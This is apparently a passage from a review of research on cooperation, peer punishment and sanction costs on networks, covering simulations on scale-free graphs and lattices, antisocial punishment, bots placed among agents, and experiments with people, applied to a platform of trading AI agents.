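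Santos and Pacheco found in 2005 that, even without sanctions, cooperation does very well on scale-free graphs, where a few hubs have very many neighbours. Masuda explains why in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*. As long as the average deal has a positive payoff, an agent with many neighbours earns more in total, so its neighbours tend to copy it. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defecting hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 150, but once they have all copied it, it earns nothing. A cooperating hub earns 100 once its neighbours have copied it. Hubs therefore tend to settle on cooperation.

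*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* finds that the size of the advantage depends strongly on the update rule. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, argue for moderate inequality in the number of neighbours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, find that under weak selection a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has more neighbours.

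Masuda tested what happens if each connection costs something to maintain. The simulations had 5,000 agents with eight neighbours on average. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Every agent also paid a charge h for each neighbour. On a regular graph the charge made no difference, because everyone paid the same. On a scale-free graph, the hubs' advantage began to disappear once h reached about 0.24:

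| Charge per neighbour (h) | Where the scale-free graph had more cooperators than the regular one |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

When the charge was above 0.24, each extra neighbour lowered an agent's payoff, so hubs earned less than other agents and copied their strategies. With a charge of 2 or more, cooperation stayed near its starting level of 50% for thousands of rounds, but only because the agents with few neighbours almost never changed strategy.

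Peer monitoring can work like this charge, because an agent that pays to check each partner's record does so for every connection, whether or not anyone defects. In Masuda's game, a monitoring cost of about a quarter of what a cooperator earns from another cooperator would end the hubs' lead. A platform that funds enforcement with a fee per connection could have the same problem. A flat fee per agent would avoid it, because it lowers every payoff by the same amount. Charges can also help if agents can choose between institutions. *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions* finds that when a costly institution exists beside a free one, defectors mostly join the free one and cooperators can do better in the costly one.

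Fines and rewards were interchangeable on regular graphs, but Masuda's result also implies that they aren't on scale-free graphs. Using a fine of F per deal instead of an equal reward leaves every agent with F less per deal, which is equivalent to a connection charge of F. Masuda didn't simulate fines, but a fine of 0.5 will probably promote cooperation less than a reward of 0.5 on a scale-free graph.

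### The hub's enforcement bill

Under peer punishment, a hub also has more defectors to fine. A cooperator that fines 50 defecting neighbours pays 50E. The table shows what a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours earns per round, using Ng and Shen's figures of b = 3, c = 1, F = 3 and E = 1.

| Defecting neighbours | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub doesn't punish | 100 | 70 | 25 | −20 | −50 |
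| Hub fines every defector | 100 | 60 | 0 | −60 | −100 |

Suppose half the hub's neighbours defect, and one of those defectors has four partners, all cooperators. Without sanctions, the defector earns 12 and the hub earns 25. If all cooperators punish, both earn nothing, so the hub loses its lead even though each sanction takes three times as much from the defector as from the punisher. In general, punishment improves a cooperator's position relative to a particular defector only if the defector's fines from all its partners total more than the cooperator spends on all its sanctions. Here the fines total 12 and the hub spends 25.

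Hubs don't increase the total payoff that cooperators give up to punish defectors. A graph of 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average has 2,000 edges, with or without hubs. If half the agents defect at random, about 1,000 edges join a cooperator to a defector, so cooperators give up 1,000E per round in total, or 2E each on average. On a scale-free graph, though, a cooperating hub with 100 neighbours would give up about 50E.

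This burden matters because the agents in these models compare total payoffs. If they compared average payoffs per deal, a hub wouldn't look worse just because it had more defectors to fine. It also wouldn't look better just because it had more deals, and Masuda notes that averaging weakens the advantage of scale-free graphs. The hub's burden makes no difference to an agent that works out its own best move, because such an agent has no reason to compare itself with the hub.

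A defecting hub, by contrast, is easy to punish. If it has 50 cooperating neighbours, each pays only 1 to fine it, and the hub loses 150. A platform that imposes one fine per agent instead of one per deal has to account for the number of partners. A hub that cheats 50 partners saves 50, so a fine large enough to deter an agent with four partners would barely affect it.

### When punishment makes a scale-free graph worse

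Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013), in *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*, tested how little payoff punishers must give up per sanction for punishment to help on a scale-free graph. They simulated 1,000 agents with an average of four neighbours, half of them cooperators at the start. Agents updated their strategies by comparing total payoffs in pairs. In the main model, every cooperator had to punish every defector it met, so there were no second-order free-riders.

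Vukov and colleagues studied games in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. They varied T, what a defector earns from a cooperator, from 0 to 2, and S, what that cooperator earns, from −1 to 0. Without punishment, cooperators took over more than half the time in 49% of these games, compared with 25% in a well-mixed population. These games include some with T below 1, in which an agent paired with a cooperator does best by cooperating too.

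Punishment lowers T by F and S by E, which turns one game in this range into another. Lowering T helps cooperators and lowering S hurts them, so whether punishment helps them depends on how much S has to rise to offset an increase in T. Vukov and colleagues measured this along the boundary between the games that cooperators win and those they lose. To offset an increase of 1 in T, S had to rise by between 0.31 and 0.77, depending on the game. Punishment therefore helps throughout the range if E/F is below 0.31. If E/F is between 0.31 and 0.77, it helps in some games and hurts in others, and its overall effect changes from positive to negative at about 0.54. If E/F is between 0.77 and 1, it hurts throughout the range, even though each sanction lowers the defector's payoff more than the punisher's.

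In a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, cooperators are ahead if 1 + S is greater than T, so punishment helps whenever E is less than F. The same is true on the scale-free graph under weak selection, where the graph has little influence. Under stronger selection, the scale-free graph nearly doubles the share of games in which cooperators win without punishment, but E/F must be lower for punishment to increase that share further. In Ng and Shen's market, E/F is 0.33, which is low enough for punishment to help in most of these games.

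Vukov and colleagues attribute the harm especially to overburdened hubs. They report no matching runs on a regular graph, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 1 to 0.54 comes from hubs and how much from having few neighbours. Having an outside party bear E would avoid the problem, because E would then be zero for the agents. In the case Vukov and colleagues show with F = 0.1 and E = 0, cooperators won more games and lost none they had won before.

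They also tested what happens when cooperators can choose not to punish. Each run started with equal numbers of punishing cooperators, non-punishing cooperators and defectors, and always ended with only one of the three. When cooperation won, punishing and non-punishing cooperators were about equally likely to take over, and the result depended heavily on the hubs' starting strategies. Punishment moved the boundary between games where cooperation wins and games where it loses only about half as far as when every cooperator punished.

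An operator could therefore try to secure cooperation by making the hubs punish, but the hubs would then bear the largest costs. Giving each hub a fixed punishment budget might help. Similarly, *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* finds that cooperators on scale-free graphs do far better if each divides one fixed cost of cooperating among its neighbours than if it bears the full cost for each of them. However, a hub with a fixed punishment budget would also impose a smaller fine on each defecting neighbour.

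### Unequal power, gains and decision rules

Agents with the same number of neighbours can still differ in their power to punish. Suppose half of them can impose a fine of 3 and the other half can't fine anyone. A defector saves 1 with each partner and treats all its partners alike, so it is deterred only if more than a third of them can fine it. If partners are assigned at random, the share of agents that are not deterred is:

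| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with too few punishers to deter them | 31% | 14% | 7% |

The average fine per deal is 1.5 in every column, which would be enough if all agents had equal power. A sparse graph gives each agent a smaller sample of partners, so more agents end up with too few who can punish. An operator that knows which agents can punish could fix this by giving every agent at least two punishers among its four partners. An agent that can tell which partners are powerless could still cheat only those.

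Unequal gains from defecting also raise the fine needed. If defecting saves some agents 0.5 per deal and others 1.5, a uniform fine has to exceed 1.5 to deter every agent that calculates its own best move. An operator could fine each agent according to its own gain, but would first have to find out each agent's gain.

Of the ways agents can differ, their decision rules affect the saving from sparsity most. A fine just large enough to spread cooperation among agents that copy their neighbours on a sparse graph doesn't deter agents that calculate their own payoff. If a platform has both kinds, the calculating agents will keep defecting at that fine, whatever their neighbours do.

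*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a graph of ordinary agents that cooperate or defect, with "intelligent agents", or bots, placed among them at random. The ordinary agents follow death-birth updating and copy only each other. The bots follow a fixed rule that can treat cooperators and defectors differently. The model is meant for networks of people and AI, but it also fits a platform where the operator places its own enforcement agents among its customers' agents.

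For the donation game on a regular graph, their general formula implies that ordinary agents will cooperate more than half the time, in the long run, if the share of bots exceeds

(ck − b) / ((k − 1)(c + Δ)),

where Δ is how much more a cooperator earns from a bot than a defector does. Fu and colleagues consider neutral bots, which give nothing to anyone, and bots that resemble tit-for-tat, which cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The formula can also cover bots that only punish, by fining each defecting neighbour 3. With b = 3 and c = 1, the shares needed are:

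| | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral bots (Δ = 0) | 33% | 78% | 98% |
| Tit-for-tat bots (Δ = 2) | 11% | 26% | 33% |
| Punishing bots (Δ = 3) | 8% | 19% | 24% |

Neutral bots help only because they leave ordinary agents with fewer ordinary neighbours. If a share p of agents are bots, an ordinary agent's ordinary neighbour has, on average, 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p) ordinary neighbours. Cooperation is favoured when b/c exceeds that number, which is the rule b/c > k with a smaller k. Adding neutral bots is an inefficient way to make a graph sparser, because agents get no trade from them.

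Punishing bots are a better guide to the cost of sanctions. At these thresholds, a defector's fines average 0.25 per deal when it has four neighbours and 0.73 when it has a hundred, so the sparse graph needs about a third as much punishment per deal. Fu and colleagues don't estimate what bots cost, and they say the trade-off between cost and results is not fully understood.

An outside institution still needs a fine above c − b/k to spread cooperation among the copiers, however many permanent defectors there are. A cooperator loses c by dealing with a permanent defector and an ordinary defector gets nothing, so Δ is −c and the share of permanent defectors drops out of the formula. But the institution has to keep fining the permanent defectors every round, so its spending never falls to zero.

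Cooperation was highest when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network, in simulations with 800 agents, four neighbours each and b/c = 3.5. Fu and colleagues' formula gives a long-run share of cooperators among ordinary agents of 42% without bots. With 45% bots, the share is 56% if the bots are neutral and 78% if they resemble tit-for-tat. When there are more bots than the optimum, many ordinary agents have hardly any ordinary neighbours to copy, so clusters of cooperators can't form and strategies can't spread. If nearly every agent is a bot, the share of cooperators among the rest falls to 50%, as if payoffs made no difference.

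The optimum therefore comes from the rule that ordinary agents copy only each other. Agents that calculate their best move wouldn't need ordinary neighbours to learn from, so adding punishing bots would only mean more fines. The formula also assumes weak selection and randomly placed bots. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models controlled the bots, some of them placed at hubs, and again found a minimum and an optimum number of bots.

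### Defectors that punish cooperators

Agents can also sanction cooperators, which may be the most damaging kind of inequality if defectors have the same power to punish as everyone else. In 2010, Rand and colleagues showed that such "antisocial" punishment can stop cooperative mutants from invading a population of defectors on a lattice, according to Hauser, Nowak and Rand's *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*. Nakamaru, a co-author of the 2010 study, describes it as using a rule under which payoffs affect only an agent's chance of survival.

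Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, reply that the outcome depends on the size of the lattice. They simulate the same lattice game as Helbing and colleagues, with punishing and non-punishing versions of cooperators and defectors, except that the punishing defectors fine cooperators instead of other defectors. Both kinds of punisher impose the same fine and give up the same amount of payoff to do so.

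At r = 3.8, where cooperators can survive without punishment, antisocial punishers had little effect and survived only in a small range where sanctions cost very little. When each sanction cost E = 0.1, punishing cooperators replaced the non-punishing ones once the fine F reached about 0.06, and eliminated all defectors at about 0.09. (Szolnoki and Perc report four times these values because they give the total fine from all four partners.) Helbing and colleagues needed a fine of about 0.08 at the same r, but their sanctions were cheaper and their model had no antisocial punishers.

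At r = 3, cooperators need punishment to survive. If the population contains only punishing cooperators and punishing defectors, the cooperators die out whatever the values of F and E. A likely reason is that, along a straight border, an agent on either side imposes seven sanctions and receives seven. The fines and costs therefore lower both sides' payoffs equally, and defectors win as they would without punishment.

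Defectors that don't punish changed the outcome. Next to punishing cooperators, such a defector receives the same fines as an antisocial punisher but keeps the 7E that the antisocial punisher spends on punishing along a straight border. It therefore spreads into the antisocial punishers' territory. Punishing cooperators can beat it because they fine it and it doesn't fine them back. So a thin layer of non-punishing defectors forms around the cooperators and moves outward, and the cooperators follow. Once the antisocial punishers have gone, the cooperators take over the layer as well.

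In one test on a lattice of 40,000 agents, with F = 0.2 and E = 0.075, Szolnoki and Perc placed a large and a small cluster of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers. Only the small cluster had a protective layer. It filled the lattice after 2,000 rounds, while the large cluster shrank.

From a random start, this rescue needed a large lattice and some luck. In a run with 640,000 agents, cooperators almost died out before one small cluster began to grow among the non-punishing defectors. A platform with a few thousand agents would probably lose its last punishing cooperators before such a cluster could grow. Szolnoki and Perc also tried the survival-based rule from the 2010 study and saw the same sequence, but slower. A large lattice doesn't fully answer the earlier finding, though, because the protective layer can't form without non-punishing defectors. If antisocial punishers have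 already taken over, a few new cooperators among them will have no such protection.

Unexpectedly, a higher sanctioning cost (E) can ultimately help cooperators, because it puts antisocial punishers at a disadvantage against defectors that don't punish. At r = 3, punishing cooperators took over when F was 0.2 and E was 0.09. At a lower cost, such as E = 0.016 with F = 0.13, the two kinds of defector and the punishing cooperators replaced one another in an endless cycle. At even lower costs, antisocial punishers won. If E was too high relative to F, defectors won. An operator that reduces the cost of sanctions to almost nothing to relieve its hubs could therefore help agents that punish cooperators.

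*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) finds a similar danger with pool punishment. Cooperators can contribute to a pool that punishes defectors, and defectors to one that punishes cooperators. Each pool also punishes agents on its own side that don't contribute. In a well-mixed population, very small contributions led to antisocial punishment and very large ones to no punishment. Prosocial punishment did best when agents gave up about as much to contribute to the pool as to cooperate.

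Salahshour also compared this population with a lattice of 40,000 agents, each with eight neighbours. In most cases, both kinds of pool had to deliver more punishment per unit contributed to become established on the lattice. But cooperators' pools replaced defectors' pools at a much lower r. Sparse interaction therefore made punishment pools harder to establish but more likely to punish defectors.

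Frequent experimentation can remove the benefit of punishment. Hauser and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 100 agents that often switched to a random strategy, with F = 1 and E = 0.3. Punishment promoted cooperation only if the model ruled out antisocial punishment (punishing cooperators). Otherwise, random switching produced as many agents that punished cooperators as agents that punished defectors, and the effects cancelled. Hauser and colleagues report that *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) also found that antisocial punishment made punishment much less effective.

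An operator can prevent much of this by checking the deal record before it lets an agent impose a sanction. This removes antisocial punishers' power without relying on a layer of defectors to hold them back, but it adds work to every sanction, and agents may still file false reports about deals the platform can't see. The operator would have fewer deals to check on a sparse graph, though a hub's complaints could account for much of the work.

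## Experiments with people on networks

In simulations, researchers choose the rule by which agents change strategy, such as copying successful neighbours. Experiments with people can test whether a fixed, sparse graph supports cooperation when players decide for themselves. Most of these experiments leave out punishment, and even without it, their results conflict on whether the graph helps.

### Fixed neighbours without punishment

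*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that support the theory. In the first, 109 students played 50 rounds on rings of about eight people. In each round, a player either paid to help both neighbours or did nothing, with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours, but declined when the experimenters shuffled everyone's position each round.

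In the second experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online in groups of about 24. The experimenters set b/c to 2, 4 or 6 and gave each player 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (k). In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k and kept falling in the other six, as the rule b/c > k predicts. It also fell when b/c exceeded k but players changed position every round. In the steady groups, cooperators ended up next to other cooperators, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

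Most other experiments found no benefit from fixed neighbours. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) put 169 people on a square lattice with eight neighbours each. Cooperation started above 50% but fell to about 20% within roughly 25 rounds, the same level as when the experimenters shuffled the players. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed data from 400 people on four-by-four lattices and found no significant difference between fixed and shuffled neighbours.

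Rand and colleagues reply that in most of the earlier experiments, b/c was too low for the number of neighbours. For games without a simple b and c, they calculate an equivalent ratio. Their reply explains both lattice results above, but not a much larger experiment that researchers have since repeated with language models. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 people on a lattice and 604 on an uneven network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The ratio was high enough for the number of neighbours on both networks, but cooperation still fell from about 60% to about 30%, following nearly identical curves.

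| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Did fixed neighbours help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, students | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.67 | Only at first |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2012 | 4 | 3 | No |

Rand and colleagues object that each of the two large networks was run only once. This is a fair statistical objection, because players on the same network influence each other and so count as a single observation. Still, two networks of more than 600 people are closer in size to the simulated populations than rings of 8 or 24 are. Hubs did not increase cooperation in the network with uneven numbers of connections.

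### People mostly don't copy the top earner

In the formulas, the fine is lower by b/k only if agents copy successful neighbours. Grujić and colleagues tested for this copying in their 2010 data. More than 70% of moves matched the last move of the player's best-earning neighbour, but the researchers found about as many matches when they reassigned the players' recorded moves to random places on the lattice. Chance matches were common because there were only two moves to choose from and most players defected most of the time.

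In the 2012 analysis, matches were slightly but significantly more common than expected by chance, and players were more likely to switch strategy when the other strategy had earned more. Players also often switched when all four neighbours had made the same move as they had, which no copying rule would produce. Such switches break up clusters of cooperators. On the larger networks, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed players their neighbours' payoffs and found that these didn't predict what players did next.

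Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Players who had just defected didn't respond this way, and some became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the last part of the 2010 experiment, 91 of the 169 players followed it, while 69 always or mostly defected.

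This means the small fines that deter copiers on a sparse graph probably wouldn't deter people, because they would still earn more by defecting than by cooperating.

### Reciprocity gives the same threshold

Cooperation in Rand and colleagues' experiment depended on whether b/c exceeded k. This threshold follows from reciprocity as well as from copying high earners, so the result is consistent with people responding to what their neighbours do.

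Suppose each player must treat all k neighbours alike, and cooperates with a probability equal to the share of them that cooperated in the last round. A player who cooperates gives up ck. This raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1/k, because that neighbour sees one more cooperator among its own k neighbours. Across all k neighbours, that adds one act of cooperation on average, worth b to the player. Counting only the next round, the player gains from cooperating if b > ck, which is again b/c > k.

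Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play alone can't explain their result, because players in the low-ratio groups and in most earlier experiments also kept the same neighbours, and cooperation declined anyway. This isn't a strong argument, because reciprocity works less well with more neighbours when a player has only one move for all of them, since a neighbour with six partners hardly reacts to a change in one. Shuffling the players doesn't show whether clusters or repeated dealings sustain cooperation, because it removes both at once.

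Suri and Watts (2011) ran a better test in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. They put people in networks of 24, gave each person five fixed neighbours for ten rounds, and varied only how those neighbours were connected to each other. At one extreme, the players formed four separate groups of six, in which everyone was connected to everyone else. At the other, they formed a random graph with a clustering coefficient of only 0.09. Players couldn't tell from the screen which kind of network they were in. The kind of network made no significant difference to contributions.

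Suri and Watts then added artificial players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People matched low contributors as readily as high ones, and a generous player affected only its direct neighbours. So clustering conditional cooperators together may not help, because they can lower each other's contributions as easily as raise them. However, Rand and colleagues calculated that b/c was only 2.67 in this game, so cooperation should have declined on all five networks. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with b/c above k.

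If reciprocity is what sustains cooperation, AI agents need to keep the same partners and be able to recognise them, and the shape of the rest of the graph hardly matters. An operator could also let agents treat each partner separately. Most of these experiments didn't allow this, so players could refuse to help a defector only by refusing all their other partners too.

### When people can move or choose partners

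In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, groups of 20 people moved around a grid of 64 cells and played against whoever was next to them. Cooperation fell from about 40% to 20%, much as in earlier experiments on fixed grids. Small clusters of cooperators often formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as members on the edge moved away from defectors or started defecting.

Movement also raised the average number of neighbours from 2.4 to about 4, as players wanted more partners because they earned more in total. The payoffs were equivalent to b/c = 3, which was above the average number of neighbours at the start and below it by the end.

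Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could often change their connections, one at a time, because they dropped defectors and connected with cooperators. Cooperation declined when they could do so only rarely.

### Adding punishment to a ring

*Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing the question directly. In the experiment, 225 students in China each played 50 rounds against two others at a time. In one treatment the experimenters reshuffled the partners every round, and in another the players kept the same two neighbours on a ring. In a third, players on a ring could also punish, which reduced their own payoff by 1 and the target's by 4. The table gives the medians.

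| | Partners reshuffled | Same two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4% cooperation, payoff 0.62 | 38% cooperation, payoff 1.52 |
| Punishment available | Not tested | 37% cooperation, payoff 0.58 |

The fixed ring greatly increased cooperation. This is slightly surprising, because b/c and k were both 2 in this game, so the ratio only equalled the threshold. Adding punishment to the ring did not increase cooperation further, and it eliminated the gain in payoffs. After the first ten rounds, cooperation on the ring rose slowly without punishment and fell slowly with it. Cooperators were less likely to be next to each other when punishment was possible.

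Most of the lost payoff was probably the direct cost of punishing. Players used punishment in about 7% of their moves, mostly in place of defecting. Someone who punishes a neighbour instead of defecting gives up 2 and takes a further 3 from the neighbour, so the two of them lose 5 together. With two neighbours, that comes to about 0.7 per player per round, out of a fall of 0.94. (This treats medians as averages, so it is only approximate.)

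When each player had four neighbours, median cooperation was 9.0% without punishment and 9.4% with it. Players who cooperated more tended to earn less when punishment was available. Li and colleagues conclude that punishment does more damage in larger neighbourhoods. But with four neighbours, b/c was only half of k, and cooperation had nearly collapsed even without punishment.

### The missing fourth treatment

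We can't tell from these results whether the ring made punishment cheaper. We would need the treatment missing from the table, which combines punishment with reshuffled partners. The published results are compatible with very different outcomes in that treatment. If punishment had left cooperation at 4% and cut the median payoff by 2, the ring would have reduced the damage from punishing by about half. If punishment had instead raised cooperation to 20% with little loss of payoff, the ring would have made punishment less effective.

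Li and colleagues left this treatment out because they expected it to be very similar to earlier experiments, in which costly punishment had often failed to help. But those experiments had different participants, so they can't replace a matched comparison. Even with the fourth treatment, a lower cost on the ring could have come from playing repeatedly with the same partners rather than from the graph. Separating the two would take another treatment in which players keep the same partners in a small, fully connected group.

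The form of punishment also limits the experiment as evidence about fines. In most public goods experiments, players first see who contributed and then decide whether to pay to fine others. In Li and colleagues' game, players chose each round whether to cooperate, defect or punish, so a player who punished could not also cooperate or defect in that round.

Players could already sanction a neighbour more cheaply by defecting than by punishing. A player that switched from cooperating to defecting gained 2 and took 4 from its neighbour. Punishing instead of defecting cost the player 2 and took only 3 more from the neighbour, so the real ratio of cost to fine was 2 to 3, much worse than the 1 to 4 in the instructions.

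Second, players moved at the same time, so they could punish a defection only in the next round, when the target might already have gone back to cooperating.

Finally, punishment may have also harmed cooperators. The paper classifies each player in a round as a cooperator, a defector or a punisher, which suggests that one move applied to both neighbours. If so, someone who punished a defector on one side also took 4 from a cooperator on the other. This could explain why cooperators had more trouble staying together. A platform that lets agents fine a named partner after a deal would avoid all three problems, so the result is weak evidence against such fines.

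### Restricting who can punish whom

Two other experiments kept a shared pot for the whole group and changed only the enforcement. In *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010), 264 people played in groups of four, and the network determined whose contributions each player saw and whom they could fine. Each player had 25 tokens per round. A token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, and taking a token from another player cost half a token. The experimenters formed new groups at random in each of the 15 rounds, so players had little chance to build relationships.

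Without fines, the average payoff would be 25 plus 0.6 times the average number of tokens contributed. The last column shows the loss from punishment, which is this figure minus the actual average payoff. Enforcers' spending makes up a third of that loss, and the fines make up the rest.

| Who watches and can fine whom | Links | Share contributed | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
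| Everyone, everyone else | 12 | 56% | 31.6 | 1.8 |
| Circle, both neighbours | 8 | 55% | 28.6 | 4.6 |
| Star, in both directions | 6 | 51% | 30.7 | 2.0 |
| Circle, next player only | 4 | 60% | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| Triangle, with one player left out | 6 | 45% | 30.4 | 1.4 |
| One-way triangle, with one player left out | 3 | 38% | 28.1 | 2.6 |
| One guard, the other three | 3 | 33% | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| Line, next player only | 3 | 25% | 27.6 | 1.2 |

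Contributions were almost the same in the complete network and the two-way circle, but the circle lost more than two and a half times as much to punishment. Carpenter and colleagues think this is a coordination problem. When three people can fine a free-rider, each holds back a little because the others may fine them too. With fewer enforcers, each one imposes heavier fines. In Shreedhar and colleagues' resource experiment, by contrast, the complete network had the most punishment. Having fewer enforcers can therefore raise or lower the total spent on punishment.

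In the one-way circle, each player monitored one other person instead of three, and contributions were as high as in the complete network. But players lost more than twice as much to fines, so the circle is cheaper if monitoring is the main expense, but not if fines are. Carpenter and colleagues didn't charge players for monitoring, so the payoffs leave out the most obvious saving from a sparse graph.

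They also estimate that adding links raises payoffs up to about four links, lowers them between roughly five and eight, and raises them again beyond that. This estimate comes from a curve fitted to only five link counts, and networks with the same count could have quite different payoffs. It is safer to conclude that contributions were lower in every network that left at least one player unwatched.

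### Same information, fewer punishers

In *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games*, Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2014) varied only who could punish whom. Their 84 groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds, and every player saw all contributions and all fines. Each sanction cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, as in Ng and Shen's market. In some groups, everyone could punish everyone else. In others, the players were split into two pairs and could punish only their partner, or three players could punish each other while the fourth could neither punish nor be punished.

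With fewer enforcers, a player also faces a lower maximum fine. The researchers therefore ran the two restricted networks twice, once with a limit of two sanction tokens per target and once with a higher limit that restored the maximum fine to 18. The last column shows how many more tokens a group contributed than groups without punishment, per token it spent on sanctions.

| Who can punish | Contributed, out of 40 | Spent on sanctions | Group earnings | Extra contributions per token spent |
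|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.5 | 0 | 71.5 | |
| Everyone | 26.0 | 2.5 | 69.5 | 5.3 |
| Pairs, low limit | 14.9 | 1.2 | 68.4 | 2.1 |
| Pairs, high limit | 16.9 | 1.7 | 67.3 | 2.6 |
| Three of four, low limit | 19.9 | 2.3 | 66.8 | 3.2 |
| Three of four, high limit | 23.7 | 1.7 | 71.3 | 6.4 |

Pairs spent the least on punishment but gained the least from it. Each token spent on punishment destroys a total of 4 tokens, while each extra token contributed creates 0.6. A token of punishment therefore had to raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens to make up for the loss, and contributions didn't quite rise that much in any network. Most differences in earnings were too small to be statistically reliable, but pairs contributed significantly less than groups where everyone could punish.

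The limit on fines explains only part of this. A player who kept all ten tokens gained 6 by doing so. Under the low limit, their partner could take at most 6 from them, which only cancelled the gain. Under the high limit, the partner could take 18. Contributions were slightly higher then, but the difference wasn't significant, perhaps because players seldom used the extra power. They may have been reluctant to destroy most of a partner's earnings.

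In the groups with a member no one could punish, that player contributed 3.9 tokens a round, compared with 5.9 for each of the others, and earned 20.8 instead of 16.0. The others contributed nearly as much as players in the complete network. One agent that can't be sanctioned therefore needn't ruin cooperation in a small group, although it takes a larger share of the gains.

### Cheap sanctions in a changing population

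*Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) reanalyses a public goods experiment that Egas and Riedl published in 2008. People played six rounds in groups of three and never met the same person twice. The network is the record of who had played with whom. Since the players had no fixed neighbours, the experiment does not test punishment on a fixed, sparse graph.

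Four versions allowed punishment, and in these a sanction cost the punisher 1 or 3 and took 1 or 3 from the target. Contributions were highest when a sanction cost 1 and took 3. In every version, including one without punishment, people contributed more after playing with generous partners. When a sanction cost 1 and took 3, Bond also found an effect on people three steps away. Each extra unit a player contributed went with an extra 0.08 from someone who had met a partner of that player's partner.

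The evidence for these longer chains is weaker than the evidence that cheap sanctions affect contributions. The effect at two steps was smaller than at three and only marginally significant, which is odd if influence passes from one person to the next. Bond also found little evidence that the fines themselves produced the chains, and suggests that the rules may have changed people's idea of what was normal.

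If good behaviour does spread this way, a sparse graph would slow it down. After three rounds in changing groups of three, one player's example can reach up to 26 other people, compared with six on a ring where everyone has two neighbours. A fixed graph would also slow the spread of bad behaviour, so whether the slowdown helps depends on how the population behaves at the start.

### Retaliation

Players on a fixed graph meet their punishers again, and some retaliate. Leibbrandt and colleagues could measure this because each player kept the same identifying letter throughout. For each token a player spent punishing another, the punished player spent 0.16 to 0.18 more tokens punishing that player in the next round. This happened whether the original punisher had contributed more or less than the rest of the group. Revenge was a major reason people punished high contributors.

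Revenge raises the cost of a sanction. A punisher who contributes more than average pays 1 token for the sanction and then loses about another 0.5 in the next round, since each token spent on revenge takes 3 from the punisher. The ratio of cost to fine rises from 0.33 to almost 0.5. Some pairs may have disliked each other from the start, in which case part of this loss would have happened without the sanction.

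Li and colleagues suggest that punishment may have failed on their ring partly because punished players saw it as an attack rather than a request to cooperate, and retaliated. They cite earlier experiments in which two players punished each other for several rounds without becoming more cooperative, but they don't report how often this happened on the ring. Small sanctions can also reduce contributions without any retaliation. In Leibbrandt and colleagues' pairs, players contributed 0.42 tokens less for each sanction token they received under the low limit, but 0.30 more under the high limit.

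Retaliation could also explain why having only one enforcer led to such different results in the two experiments. In the one-way circle of Carpenter and colleagues, each player had a single enforcer they couldn't punish in return, and contributions were the highest of any network. In Leibbrandt and colleagues' pairs, each player could punish their only enforcer, and contributions were barely higher than without punishment. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the price of a sanction and how long groups stayed together.

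Carpenter and colleagues compared the two arrangements more directly. In the triangles, players fined non-contributors 51% of the time when links went one way and 18% when they went both ways. The researchers suggest that players with two-way links were afraid of starting a feud. But group members fined each other simultaneously and then moved to new groups, so nobody could retaliate for a particular fine. The players may have brought the fear from ordinary life. Or, since two players could fine a free-rider in the two-way triangle, each may have left it to the other.

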